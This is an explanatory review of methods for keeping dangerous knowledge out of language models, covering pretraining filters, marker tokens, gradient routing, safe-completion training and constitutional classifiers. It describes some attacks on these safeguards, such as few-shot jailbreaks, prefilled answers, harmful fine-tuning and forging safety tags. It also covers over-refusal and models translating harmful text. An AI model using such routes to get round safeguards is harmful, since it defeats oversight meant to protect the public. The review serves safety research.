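In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), which targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The 33% reduction they reported in harmful capability is easy to misread because it is relative to chance. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell by 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

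If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, getting a quarter of its guesses right, a score of 33.7% means that it knows about 12 answers in 100, and a score of 30.8% means that it knows about eight. By the measure Chen and colleagues used, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* achieved a 50% reduction on multiple-choice questions and 84% on the cloze version. These figures show that a filter can leave much of the target knowledge in place. They do not show which filter was better, because the two projects used different models, corpora and questions.

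Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose at the threshold they chose. When they filtered too aggressively, performance on ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. Results in mathematics were noisy, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others.

Their work on classifiers shows how hard it is to predict whether a filter will succeed. They tested six methods on synthetic documents that language models had written to be clearly harmful or clearly harmless. The most accurate method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet given a written definition of harmful content, scored 0.96 on F1, which combines the share of harmful text a classifier catches with the share of flagged text that is harmful. Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so they fine-tuned a much smaller model, which scored 0.94.

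Chen and colleagues then tried adding Sonnet as a second step after the small model. The combined filter slightly raised the resulting model's score on the weapons questions, compared with no filtering. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones. If so, a developer cannot rely on a classifier's test score and has to pretrain a model to find out what the filter does.

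Such tests are expensive. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, whose models were well below the state of the art. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for the project, said few academic or nonprofit groups can afford this kind of research. Companies can, but they avoid describing their pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, for instance, mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge, but Casper and colleagues say OpenAI's own researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on that model. They add that outsiders can't easily tell why such results differ, since developers often don't report how much data they removed.

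### Filtering single tokens

In the educational web text that Rathi and Radford used, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in them were medical. Removing these documents therefore discarded as much non-medical text as medical text, and it left behind the medical phrases scattered through the rest of the corpus.

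Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain, the subject the filter was meant to remove, because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. The filter was meant to leave the retain domain intact, and biology was the part of that domain closest to medicine. The researchers counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not public health, psychiatry or childcare.

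Loss masking and removal, their two ways of filtering a token, differ in what the model can still learn from context. Suppose a training sentence says that a nurse will insert the catheter before lunch, and the filter marks "insert the catheter". With loss masking, the model never trains on predicting the marked words but still reads them when it predicts "before lunch", so it can learn something about what they mean. With removal, placeholders replace the marked words, and the model has only the rest of the sentence to learn from.

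No ready-made collection of text has a medical label on every token, so Rathi and Radford built one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They had Claude models describe the features of an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B and pick out the medical ones. They kept 600 whose descriptions fitted well. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features unusually strongly. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of them, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter", not just the last word.

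Running Gemma over an entire corpus would have cost too much, so they used these labels to train a small classifier. It combines a model that reads left to right with one that reads right to left, because the meaning of a word like "virus" can depend on what comes after it. The classifier has 224 million parameters and reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text.

They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text and measured how well each predicted medical articles. Their "compute slowdown" is the computation used to train a filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict those articles equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was only about 30 with document filtering, compared with over 7,000 with token removal.

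These ratios can be roughly converted into model sizes. In the kind of training used, the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grows with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with some 20 million parameters. A 30-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million.

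Document filtering, like token filtering, became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in science and the humanities did not noticeably fall, although token filtering slightly weakened their performance in biology. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

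The results depend on good labels and on starting the filter early in training. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted a small share of the labels, filtering became much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively and training larger models, but the models then learned everything else somewhat less well. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. *DETER* (2026), a later study that also uses medicine, combines filtering with training that pushes the model away from medical text.

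### Which harms filtering fits

Filtering seems to work for biology but not for abusive language or willingness to obey harmful requests. Maini and colleagues, and one other team, found that removing toxic and harmful text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak, even after safety training. They suggested a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues had to reconcile these findings with their own results.

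Researchers attacked two chat models from Maini and colleagues, each with 1.7 billion parameters, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxicity and harm. They used several methods, including few-shot prompts, which show the model examples of an assistant complying before making the real request. Another language model graded the answers to 250 harmful requests on whether the chat model tried to comply and how useful the answer was. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable to the few-shot prompts and only slightly more resistant to retraining.

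O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the idea that a model needs to understand bad behaviour holds for what they call propensities, such as toxicity, attempting to comply with harmful requests and following a particular set of principles. None of these requires precise information. For example, a model can put together an insult from words it has seen in harmless text. They argue that scientific and engineering knowledge is different because it is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents, so a filter can find most of its sources.

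The authors present this as speculation, and the comparison cannot settle it because the chat models differed from the biology models in size and later training as well as in what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues also caution against extending the result to large models. The pattern does fit the evidence that Casper and colleagues reviewed in 2026. They report that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can build durable safeguards, while filtering for simple propensities or niche scientific topics does not. Filtering may fail on niche topics because a model can fill a small gap using related material that remains. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

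The warning about bleach and ammonia is hard to fit into this account, because it is precise knowledge that does not come from a small subset of documents.

### What removal gives up

Filtering affects every user in the same way. A virologist working on a vaccine and a person planning an attack would get equally poor answers from a model trained without virology. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to define the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour and took an existing benchmark as their target. Chen and colleagues leave open how precisely a filter can target harmful information, since general scientific knowledge helps people with good and bad aims alike.

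Rathi and Radford call pretraining filters "a blunt instrument". They concede that filters are hard to get right for dual-use knowledge, where a developer cares more about what the model does for a particular user than about what it knows. They still consider filtering the safer option for now, because people can easily defeat the safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

Supporters of filtering have suggested ways to give the knowledge back to people with a legitimate need. EleutherAI proposes that a company connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use material when a trusted user is asking. This could work because filtered models can still use information in the prompt, though that ability is also one of filtering's main weaknesses. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving vetted users a fully capable one. The developer would not have to train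 the second model from scratch, because filtering has most of its effect early in training, and further training could add the missing material fairly efficiently.

Both proposals separate permitted from forbidden uses by checking who the user is. The developer of an open-weight model could publish the filtered version but would have to keep the database or the fuller model on its own servers.

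## The case for keeping the material and marking it

Some researchers want to keep harmful text in the pretraining data and label or rewrite it to show what kind of text it is. They argue that filtering removes useful facts along with the harmful material, and that a model trained without examples of abuse or fraud may not recognise a request for either. Marking the text lets the model learn from all of it while the developer chooses which kind it imitates.

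The forgery argument does not rule out this approach as long as users cannot write the marker themselves. Each method's value therefore depends on who controls the marker when someone uses the model and how much of the separation comes from the data.

### Good and bad tokens

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a simple form of marking called conditional training. An automatic scorer rated each sentence in the corpus, or each line of computer code. The researchers put a "good" token in front of each one that scored above a threshold and a "bad" token in front of the rest. They trained a model on the whole marked corpus with ordinary next-token prediction. To generate text, they supplied the good token and let the model continue.

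If a document consists of sentences x₁ to xₙ with tokens c₁ to cₙ, training raises log P(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ). Generation draws from the conditional probability

P(x | good) = P(good, x) / P(good)

Suppose the scorer makes some mistakes on the invented bleach corpus, marking 95% of the 900 warnings and 10% of the 100 forum posts as good.

| Token in front | Warnings | Forum posts | Probability of the bad advice |
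|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Bad | 45 | 90 | 67% |
| None (ordinary training) | 900 | 100 | 10% |

The bad advice becomes about nine times rarer under the good token, but the model has still learned all of it. The first two rows, weighted by how often each token occurs, average to the original 10%. A more accurate scorer would bring the first row closer to zero and the second closer to 100%, so better marking also makes the bad token more useful to anyone who can type it.

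Korbak and colleagues trained models with only 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. They tried to reduce toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training.

They also tested a filter that dropped the lowest-scoring documents and repeated the others to keep the amount of training text the same. Filtering beat conditional training on code formatting and otherwise did nearly as well at reducing unwanted text. However, for personal information and code, the filtered models' output differed most from that of GPT-3, a much larger model that they used as a benchmark for general ability. In a separate test of writing working programs, filtering was the only method to match ordinary training when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Keeping the bad text therefore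 preserved more ability than filtering on some measures and less on others.

Marking worked better when it began earlier. For personal information, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 when the tokens were present from the start and 0.0018 when the researchers introduced them halfway through. They also had another language model write ten rounds of prompts designed to draw out bad text. On toxicity and personal information, conditional training held up much better than ordinary training, but the scores were still rising after the tenth round.

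Whoever runs the model controls the tokens. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's thesis, explains that for toxicity and personal information the researchers set the probability of both the "good" and "bad" tokens to zero during generation, so the model could not switch to "bad" partway through. A company could do the same on its own servers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can start with the "bad" token.

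All three tests involved tendencies that a developer rarely wants, so they provide little evidence about facts that have both permitted and forbidden uses. A toxicity scorer would mark the bleach warning as good because it is polite, and the model would then give the warning to the angry flatmate as readily as to the cleaner.

Developers may not need to mark the whole corpus. Korbak and colleagues point out that Google later got good results on toxicity with PaLM 2 after marking only a fraction of the pretraining data.

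### Safety Pretraining, part by part

Maini and colleagues treated each web page according to its harmfulness score, taking the higher of two classifiers' scores so that they would miss fewer harmful pages. They left pages that scored 0 unchanged. For pages that scored 1 to 3, they told the rewriting model to make each sentence safe even when read alone. They used pages that scored 4 or 5 to make the refusal dialogues, which a language model then turned into the moral articles. In the dialogues, they often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher, for variety.

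Korbak's tokens come at the start of a sentence, whereas the researchers inserted the harmfulness tag at random positions in unsafe passages, up to 5% of their length, and never in safe ones. The model learned to expect the tag around harmful text. During generation, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several partial answers going at once and, for each possible next step, checks how likely the model is to produce the tag immediately afterwards. It discards the half of these steps most likely to be followed by the tag and continues with the most likely of the rest.

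Maini and colleagues gave all their 1.7-billion-parameter models the same kind of instruction tuning, including examples of refusals. They then trained the models briefly on school mathematics problems, because even harmless training can make a model less likely to refuse. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded at each stage.

| Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After mathematics training |
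|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Instruction tuning made all three look safe, but the mathematics training restored most of the difference between them. To see which parts of the pipeline mattered, the researchers added them one at a time and repeated the last test. Training only on pages that scored 0 gave a worse result than standard pretraining, with a success rate of 43.8%. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, and then adding the refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%.

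The paper credits the moral articles with the largest gain, but it gives the resulting rate as 20.0% in the text and 23.0% in the chart. By either figure, the refusal dialogues produced a larger gain.

The complete method lowered the success rate by 30.5 percentage points, from 38.8% to 8.3%. Filtering and rewriting together account for 5.2 of those points, refusal dialogues for 8.5, moral articles for 2.1 and SafeBeam for 14.7. Adding the parts in a different order might change these shares. Still, about half of the improvement depends on SafeBeam, a special procedure used during generation, and more than a quarter comes from refusal dialogues, which differ from behavioural training only in their timing.

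The researchers also checked a permitted use by sending the models 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful. Safety pretraining did not seem to make the models refuse more often on this test, although the paper also mentions a modest increase in over-refusal.

SafeBeam is part of the software that runs the model, so the operator decides whether to use it. Because Maini and colleagues released their model openly, anyone can download it and generate text without SafeBeam. A hostile user could reverse the rule and keep the answers most likely to lead to the tag.

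### When the marked text should enter training

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of these interventions with the same kind of model and the same treated data. They trained four models on 600 billion tokens each. The first model's data included the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the beginning. The second and third trained on only safe text for the first 20% and 60% of training, respectively, and the fourth trained on only safe text throughout.

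The best time to introduce the treated data depended on how the researchers generated the answers. With ordinary sampling, base models were safest when the treated data was introduced after 20% or 60% of training, and least safe when it was never introduced. After mathematics training, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was usually best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. In support of this, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity separated safe from harmful text most easily when the tags had been there from the start.

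Starting early no longer gave SafeBeam an advantage under a stronger attack, which used an automated search to find strings of characters that overcome refusals. The SafeBeam models that had started at 20% or 60% resisted this attack best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once it has a general grasp of language, but they did not test this explanation.

A model that starts later also trains on less rewritten text and fewer refusals, so the experiment did not vary timing alone. Sam and colleagues reply that more treated text did not consistently make a model safer. The treated data did no obvious harm to general ability. On a trivia test, the model trained on it from the start scored 12.7%, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text.

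### Reflections written by the model

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) argues that even a perfectly safe corpus would not be enough to make a model safe, because the model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into a harmful answer. The paper tests this in MedSafetyWorld, an invented world where drugs, alone or in pairs, lead to good or bad outcomes. Saying that drug B leads to heart failure counts as safe, since patients may need to know about side effects, but naming drug B to someone who asks how to cause heart failure counts as harmful. Both answers contain the same fact, just as a warning not to mix bleach and ammonia also tells the reader how to make a toxic gas.

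The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the corpus, then taught all of them to refuse harmful requests. For one version, they removed every sentence that went from a bad outcome to its cause. The training data still included descriptions of side effects and sentences that went from good outcomes to their causes. From these, the model trained on that version learned to infer the cause of a bad outcome.

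The researchers attacked each model by writing the first word of its answer and, separately, by training it further on harmless data. The figures are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Treatment of the corpus | First word supplied | After harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sentences from bad outcomes to causes | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite those sentences as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
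| Remove every mention of a bad outcome | Near zero | Near zero |
| Remove sentences from bad outcomes to causes and add reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing every bad outcome worked, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. With reflections it was 75.0%.

The main feature of Safety Reflection Pretraining is its reflections, which are safety labels inserted into the training text. The researchers split each document into passages of up to about 100 words, ending each passage at the end of a sentence where possible. A small classifier labeled each passage "safe" or "unsafe", with a category of harm if unsafe, and the researchers inserted the label directly after the passage. After an unsafe label, they added the token that ends a text. A model trained on this corpus learns to pause every few sentences, label what it has just written, and stop writing if the label is "unsafe".

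Korbak's good token has to come from someone outside the model, whereas here the model produces the marker itself. This makes forgery harder but not impossible. One attack in MedSafetyWorld wrote a "safe" verdict at the start of the answer, and another used a plain opening word instead. The 7.6% in the table is the higher of their two success rates.

The reflections are judgments about text, though, and the same text can have both a permitted and a forbidden use. MedSafetyWorld avoids this problem by treating the direction of a question as a sign of its purpose. But a poisoner in that world could ask about the effects of one drug after another until an answer mentioned heart failure, and every question would be permitted.

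Li and colleagues also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on real web text. They added reflections to the instruction-tuning data too, so the separation doesn't come from pretraining alone. To measure what pretraining contributed, they compared against a model trained on reflections only during instruction tuning. Adding reflections in pretraining raised the share of unsafe answers the model recognised from 80% to 91%, while the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that were correct fell from 98% to 95%. The advantage persisted at sizes from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but the models without reflections in pretraining improved quickly with size.

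The results after further training depended heavily on who controlled the model. Li and colleagues assumed that customers could fine-tune the model only through the company's service. The company could then mix about 30 of its own examples into each customer's data and make every answer begin with the token that opens a reflection. With these two measures, harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time after harmless fine-tuning and 7% of the time after hostile fine-tuning, compared with 20.75% and 79.5% without them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out both measures, and Li and colleagues say protecting such models remains unsolved.

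### Storing the marked material where it can be deleted

All these methods let the model learn harmful material anywhere in its parameters. Gradient routing uses labels to control where the learning happens. Training relies on a gradient, which gives the change to each parameter that would improve the model's predictions. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiplied parts of the gradient by a mask that depended on the text. For text labelled as virology, for instance, the mask can restrict changes to a small reserved group of parameters. The developer deletes that group after training.

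The case for routing labelled material, rather than using the labels to filter it out, is that labels always miss something. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in a model's internal activity and found that words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" had become associated with it too, an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved part of the model helps predict related text, the rest of the model has less error to learn from, so even what the model learns from unlabelled material tends to collect in the reserved part.

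In their first test on a dangerous subject, researchers routed 20 words related to virology, including "virus" and "vaccine", in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the reserved parameters damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than those of virology papers. The intended difference, with greater damage on virology, appeared only after they repaired the model with brief training on web text. It persisted when they retrained the model on two virology examples, with the error up by 0.18 on virology and by 0.03 on web text.

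Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It handles text in three ways:

- Text marked for removal changes only the reserved parameters.
- When the model trains on text marked as safe, the reserved parameters are switched off, so that it learns to work without them.
- Unmarked text trains the whole model as usual.

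Shilov and colleagues measured how much unmarked material escapes into the rest of the model. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unmarked. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unmarked amount. A filter with the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. The share that escaped was smaller in larger models, though even the largest was tiny by current standards.

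They then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared the masked model with two models trained on filtered data, one without biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, the masked model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. Masking needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

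A single training run with selective gradient masking yields two models, one with the reserved parameters and one without. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Each subject has its own module, which the developer can switch on or off, so one run gives 16 combinations, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

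The modules matched filtering closely when the labels were accurate, and did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the data. In predicting the excluded subjects, the modular model was equivalent to an ordinary model 60% of the way through training and the filtered model to one 85% of the way through, so the filtered model had learned more of what it was meant to exclude. The modules still performed similarly to filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues measured prediction error rather than answers to requests, and they do not know whether instruction tuning would weaken the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any production model.

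Gradient routing goes beyond data curation because the developer also chooses which parameters learn from which text. The model still learns by next-token prediction, but what it learns from the marked text is meant to stay in reserved parameters that can be switched off. A company that hosts the model can keep those parameters on for vetted users only. For an open-weight release, it would have to delete the reserved parameters first, which would leave every user with the same gaps as filtering the training data.

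Routing, like filtering, separates subjects more easily than it separates uses. Roland and colleagues concede that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially, clean separation may be impossible with any method of this kind.

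## The case for separating uses after pretraining

A curator deciding what to do with a passage can see the passage and the page it came from, but not who will later want the information or what they will do with it. Whether a use is permitted depends on the request, the answer and the person asking, so critics of curation think the developer should let the model learn the material and decide which uses to allow once those are known.

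Behavioural training, classifiers and access rules all use information that a data curator never has. The first two can both be based on the request and the answer, and access rules depend on who is asking.

### How refusal training draws the line

To train refusals, a developer writes a policy and labels a set of requests as acceptable or not. The developer then trains the model, first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, to comply with the acceptable requests and refuse the rest.

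OpenAI used refusal training for ChatGPT's models for years. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain why the company changed its method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Refusal training works well against openly malicious requests, but it treats every request as either safe or unsafe. It also teaches the model when to refuse without teaching it much about what makes an answer dangerous.

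In one example, o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, received two prompts asking for the same technical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. It fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering problem but refused outright when the wording was slightly more suggestive of a harmful purpose. Since both prompts called for the same information, the refusal gave no protection against a person who happened to choose the engineering wording.

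If the model refuses such a prompt, it fails to help a fireworks technician, but a full answer would also help an attacker. The people who write the policy face the same choice for whole subjects. They can have the model refuse every question about virology, or they can accept that some of the answers will be dangerous.

### Scoring the answer as well as the request

OpenAI's replacement, safe-completion training, focuses mainly on the answer. In the first stage, a reasoning model receives a request, the written policy for its category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and an instruction to consult that policy. The developers record the model's reasoning and answer, and use another model to filter out unsafe answers. They then train the model on the remaining examples with only the original request as the prompt, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. It learns to choose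 among answering in full, giving only high-level guidance, and declining with a reason and a safer suggestion.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Each answer receives a safety score, s, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. It also receives a helpfulness score, h, from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a useful alternative. Suppose a user asks how thieves steal modern cars. The scores below are invented.

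| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| An account with somewhat too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| An overview of common methods and how to guard against them | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets a total score of zero, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets a low score, so training pushes the model towards the most useful answer that stays within the policy.

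OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour accordingly. The test is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, rather than whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. An answer might lower the barrier by giving a procedure or helping to fix a plan that has gone wrong, but a broad overview of car thieves' methods is acceptable. The request still matters when the user states a harmful intention. For example, if a user says they intend to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even information that it would give anyone else.

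### What safe-completions achieved

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training, and both had an architecture and training recipe similar to those of OpenAI's o4-mini. The second pair was OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking had safe-completion training but also differed from o3 in its data, architecture and general ability, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of safe-completion training. Each model answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

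In the controlled comparison, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

The team then gave human reviewers 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, each with a pair of answers, without showing them OpenAI's policy. Three to five reviewers judged each pair.

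| Reviewers' judgement | Controlled pair: refusals | Controlled pair: safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which the answer was the more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The share of answers with the worst safety rating fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the other. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grading model rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts did not change, but helpfulness rose by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 4.

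In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to an answer that offers only safety advice, so a model can gain a point without doing anything the user wanted. Reviewers also judged about one answer in ten unsafe even with the new method. Most importantly for the question of forgery, the prompts were a sample of ordinary traffic, so the figures do not measure how the models would fare against someone determined to get a particular answer.

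Safe-completion training suits subjects where the permitted use needs less detail than the forbidden one, as in much of biology. If a curator deleted the detailed procedures from the training data instead, every user of the model and every product built on it would lose them. Safe-completion training leaves the procedures in the model's parameters, where a moderator's tool can still use them, but so can anyone who bypasses the training. It works no better than curation for the warning about mixing bleach and ammonia, because the warning itself tells the reader how to make the toxic gas.

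*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method changes only what the model writes when it refuses, not which requests it refuses.

### Written policies on sensitive information

The safety score can be no better than the policy it is based on. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider everyone who might send the same message when deciding how to answer, and follow firm rules in a few especially dangerous cases.

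OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out the five values behind the October 2026 revision, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The revision also explains how a model should use past conversations, stored memories and other evidence to infer what a user intends. A model that follows this guidance considers more than a request's wording, though much of that evidence still comes from the user.

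The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged. Mowshowitz also contrasted OpenAI, which gives its models principles and rules of action, with Anthropic, whose constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue. The two approaches probably lead to the same answer to the bleach question, but are more likely to differ on cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

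In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that a model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but that no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion". According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, hazardous information counted as restricted content, but the model could transform it if the user supplied it. Sexual content involving minors was the only content this exception did not cover.

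### Harmful text inside a harmless task

A user can ask a model to do a harmless task, such as translation, on a harmful document. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models carry out such requests. They had an uncensored language model write answers to harmful questions in ten categories, including hate, self-harm and violence, and kept the 1,357 answers that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. They combined each of these texts with nine ordinary tasks and gave every combination to nine models, producing 12,213 answers per model. They then used the same classifier to determine whether each answer was harmful.

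The rate depended heavily on how much of the answer had to come from the user's text.

| Main source of the answer's content | Average share of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| The user's text | Translation 51%, summarising 40%, polishing 32% |
| The user's text and the model's knowledge | Explaining 35%, story writing 33%, extending 27% |
| The model's knowledge | Dissemination 15%, writing in a given style 10%, writing on the same topic 7% |

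The rate varied just as widely between models. Averaged over all nine tasks, it was 4% for Meta's small open model Llama 3, 36% for GPT-5.2 and 39% for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models were not reliably more careful, since the much older GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 22%. GPT-5.2, the newest of the nine models, dates from December 2025, so current models may behave differently.

A follow-up test suggests that the models could often identify harmful text. Chu and colleagues asked six of the older models to translate 94 hateful texts, and in one condition told them to check each text for safety first. With the check, five of the six produced harmful translations less than 5% of the time, and the rate for the sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell from 100% to 28%. The models nearly always refused to translate texts they had classified as harmful, so the main failure seems to have been that they did not check for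 harm unless told to.

The likely cause is a gap in the training examples. Chu and colleagues read 500 samples from a large public dataset of human preferences, of the kind developers use in behavioural training, and found none that resembled translating a harmful text. A model trained on such data learns to judge the task it is given but gets little practice at judging the material that comes with it.

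It is less clear whether the models should have refused. Chu and colleagues point to a professional code that requires translators to turn down material that could harm the public interest. But a content moderator who receives a threat in an unfamiliar language needs a faithful translation of it. A translation only mentions the threatening words, yet the study's classifier marked them as harmful whoever might need them. By that measure, Llama 3's 4% is the best result, though it might be the worst for the moderator. And if OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 to follow the exception in its 2025 rules, the study counted some translations against the model that the company intended it to give.

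The figures therefore show how often models reproduced harmful text, not how often they served a forbidden use. They also contain some measurement error, because the classifier agreed with human judges on only about 80% of a sample of answers. Still, the finding matters for the dispute over curation because nearly all the harmful content in the translation answers came from the user's own text. Removing such material from pretraining would not have kept it out of the answers.

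### Classifiers around the model

The same study gives an early indication of what outside checks can add. Chu and colleagues had four moderation programs screen the 94 hateful texts before they reached the models. With three of the programs, the models produced no harmful translations, and with the fourth, the rate was at most 5%. One of the successful programs was the classifier used to select the texts, so its success was close to guaranteed. All four programs did worse in harder tests.

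According to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), supporters of such checks reason that layers built on top of an unsafe model can prevent harm even when the model has weaknesses.

Anthropic's version, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), starts from a written list of harmful and permissible kinds of content. Anthropic also calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the one that guides Claude's behaviour. Developers use language models to generate large numbers of example requests and answers from the list, then train two classifiers on them. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. The training data also include a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms.

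The developer can protect a legitimate use by including it in the list of permissible content. For a toxic gas, the list might allow advice on ventilation and first aid but not on production. If that division proves wrong, the developer rewrites the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

Classifiers that check requests and answers separately can miss harmful exchanges, because an answer such as "the second one, but at a lower temperature" means nothing without the question. Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore introduced a classifier that reads the answer together with the whole conversation. This takes a lot of computation, so they first screen all traffic with classifiers that need less, which pass on only the suspicious exchanges.

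In a hypothetical case where a small screen uses 1% as much compute as the full classifier and passes on 1.5% of exchanges to it, the average compute per exchange is 0.01 + 0.015 × 1, or 2.5% (one fortieth) of what running the full classifier every time would use. Perez and Sharma report the same reduction for their complete system, but part of their saving came from linear probes, which are very small classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead of its text.

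The new system refused only 0.05% of production traffic, but most of those refusals could still affect people with a legitimate purpose. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are dangerous and the system blocks all of them. It refuses 500 requests per million, so the other 400 refusals affect legitimate users. Most of these users are probably students, nurses and laboratory workers whose questions resemble the dangerous ones, and they are the people the permitted uses are meant to serve.

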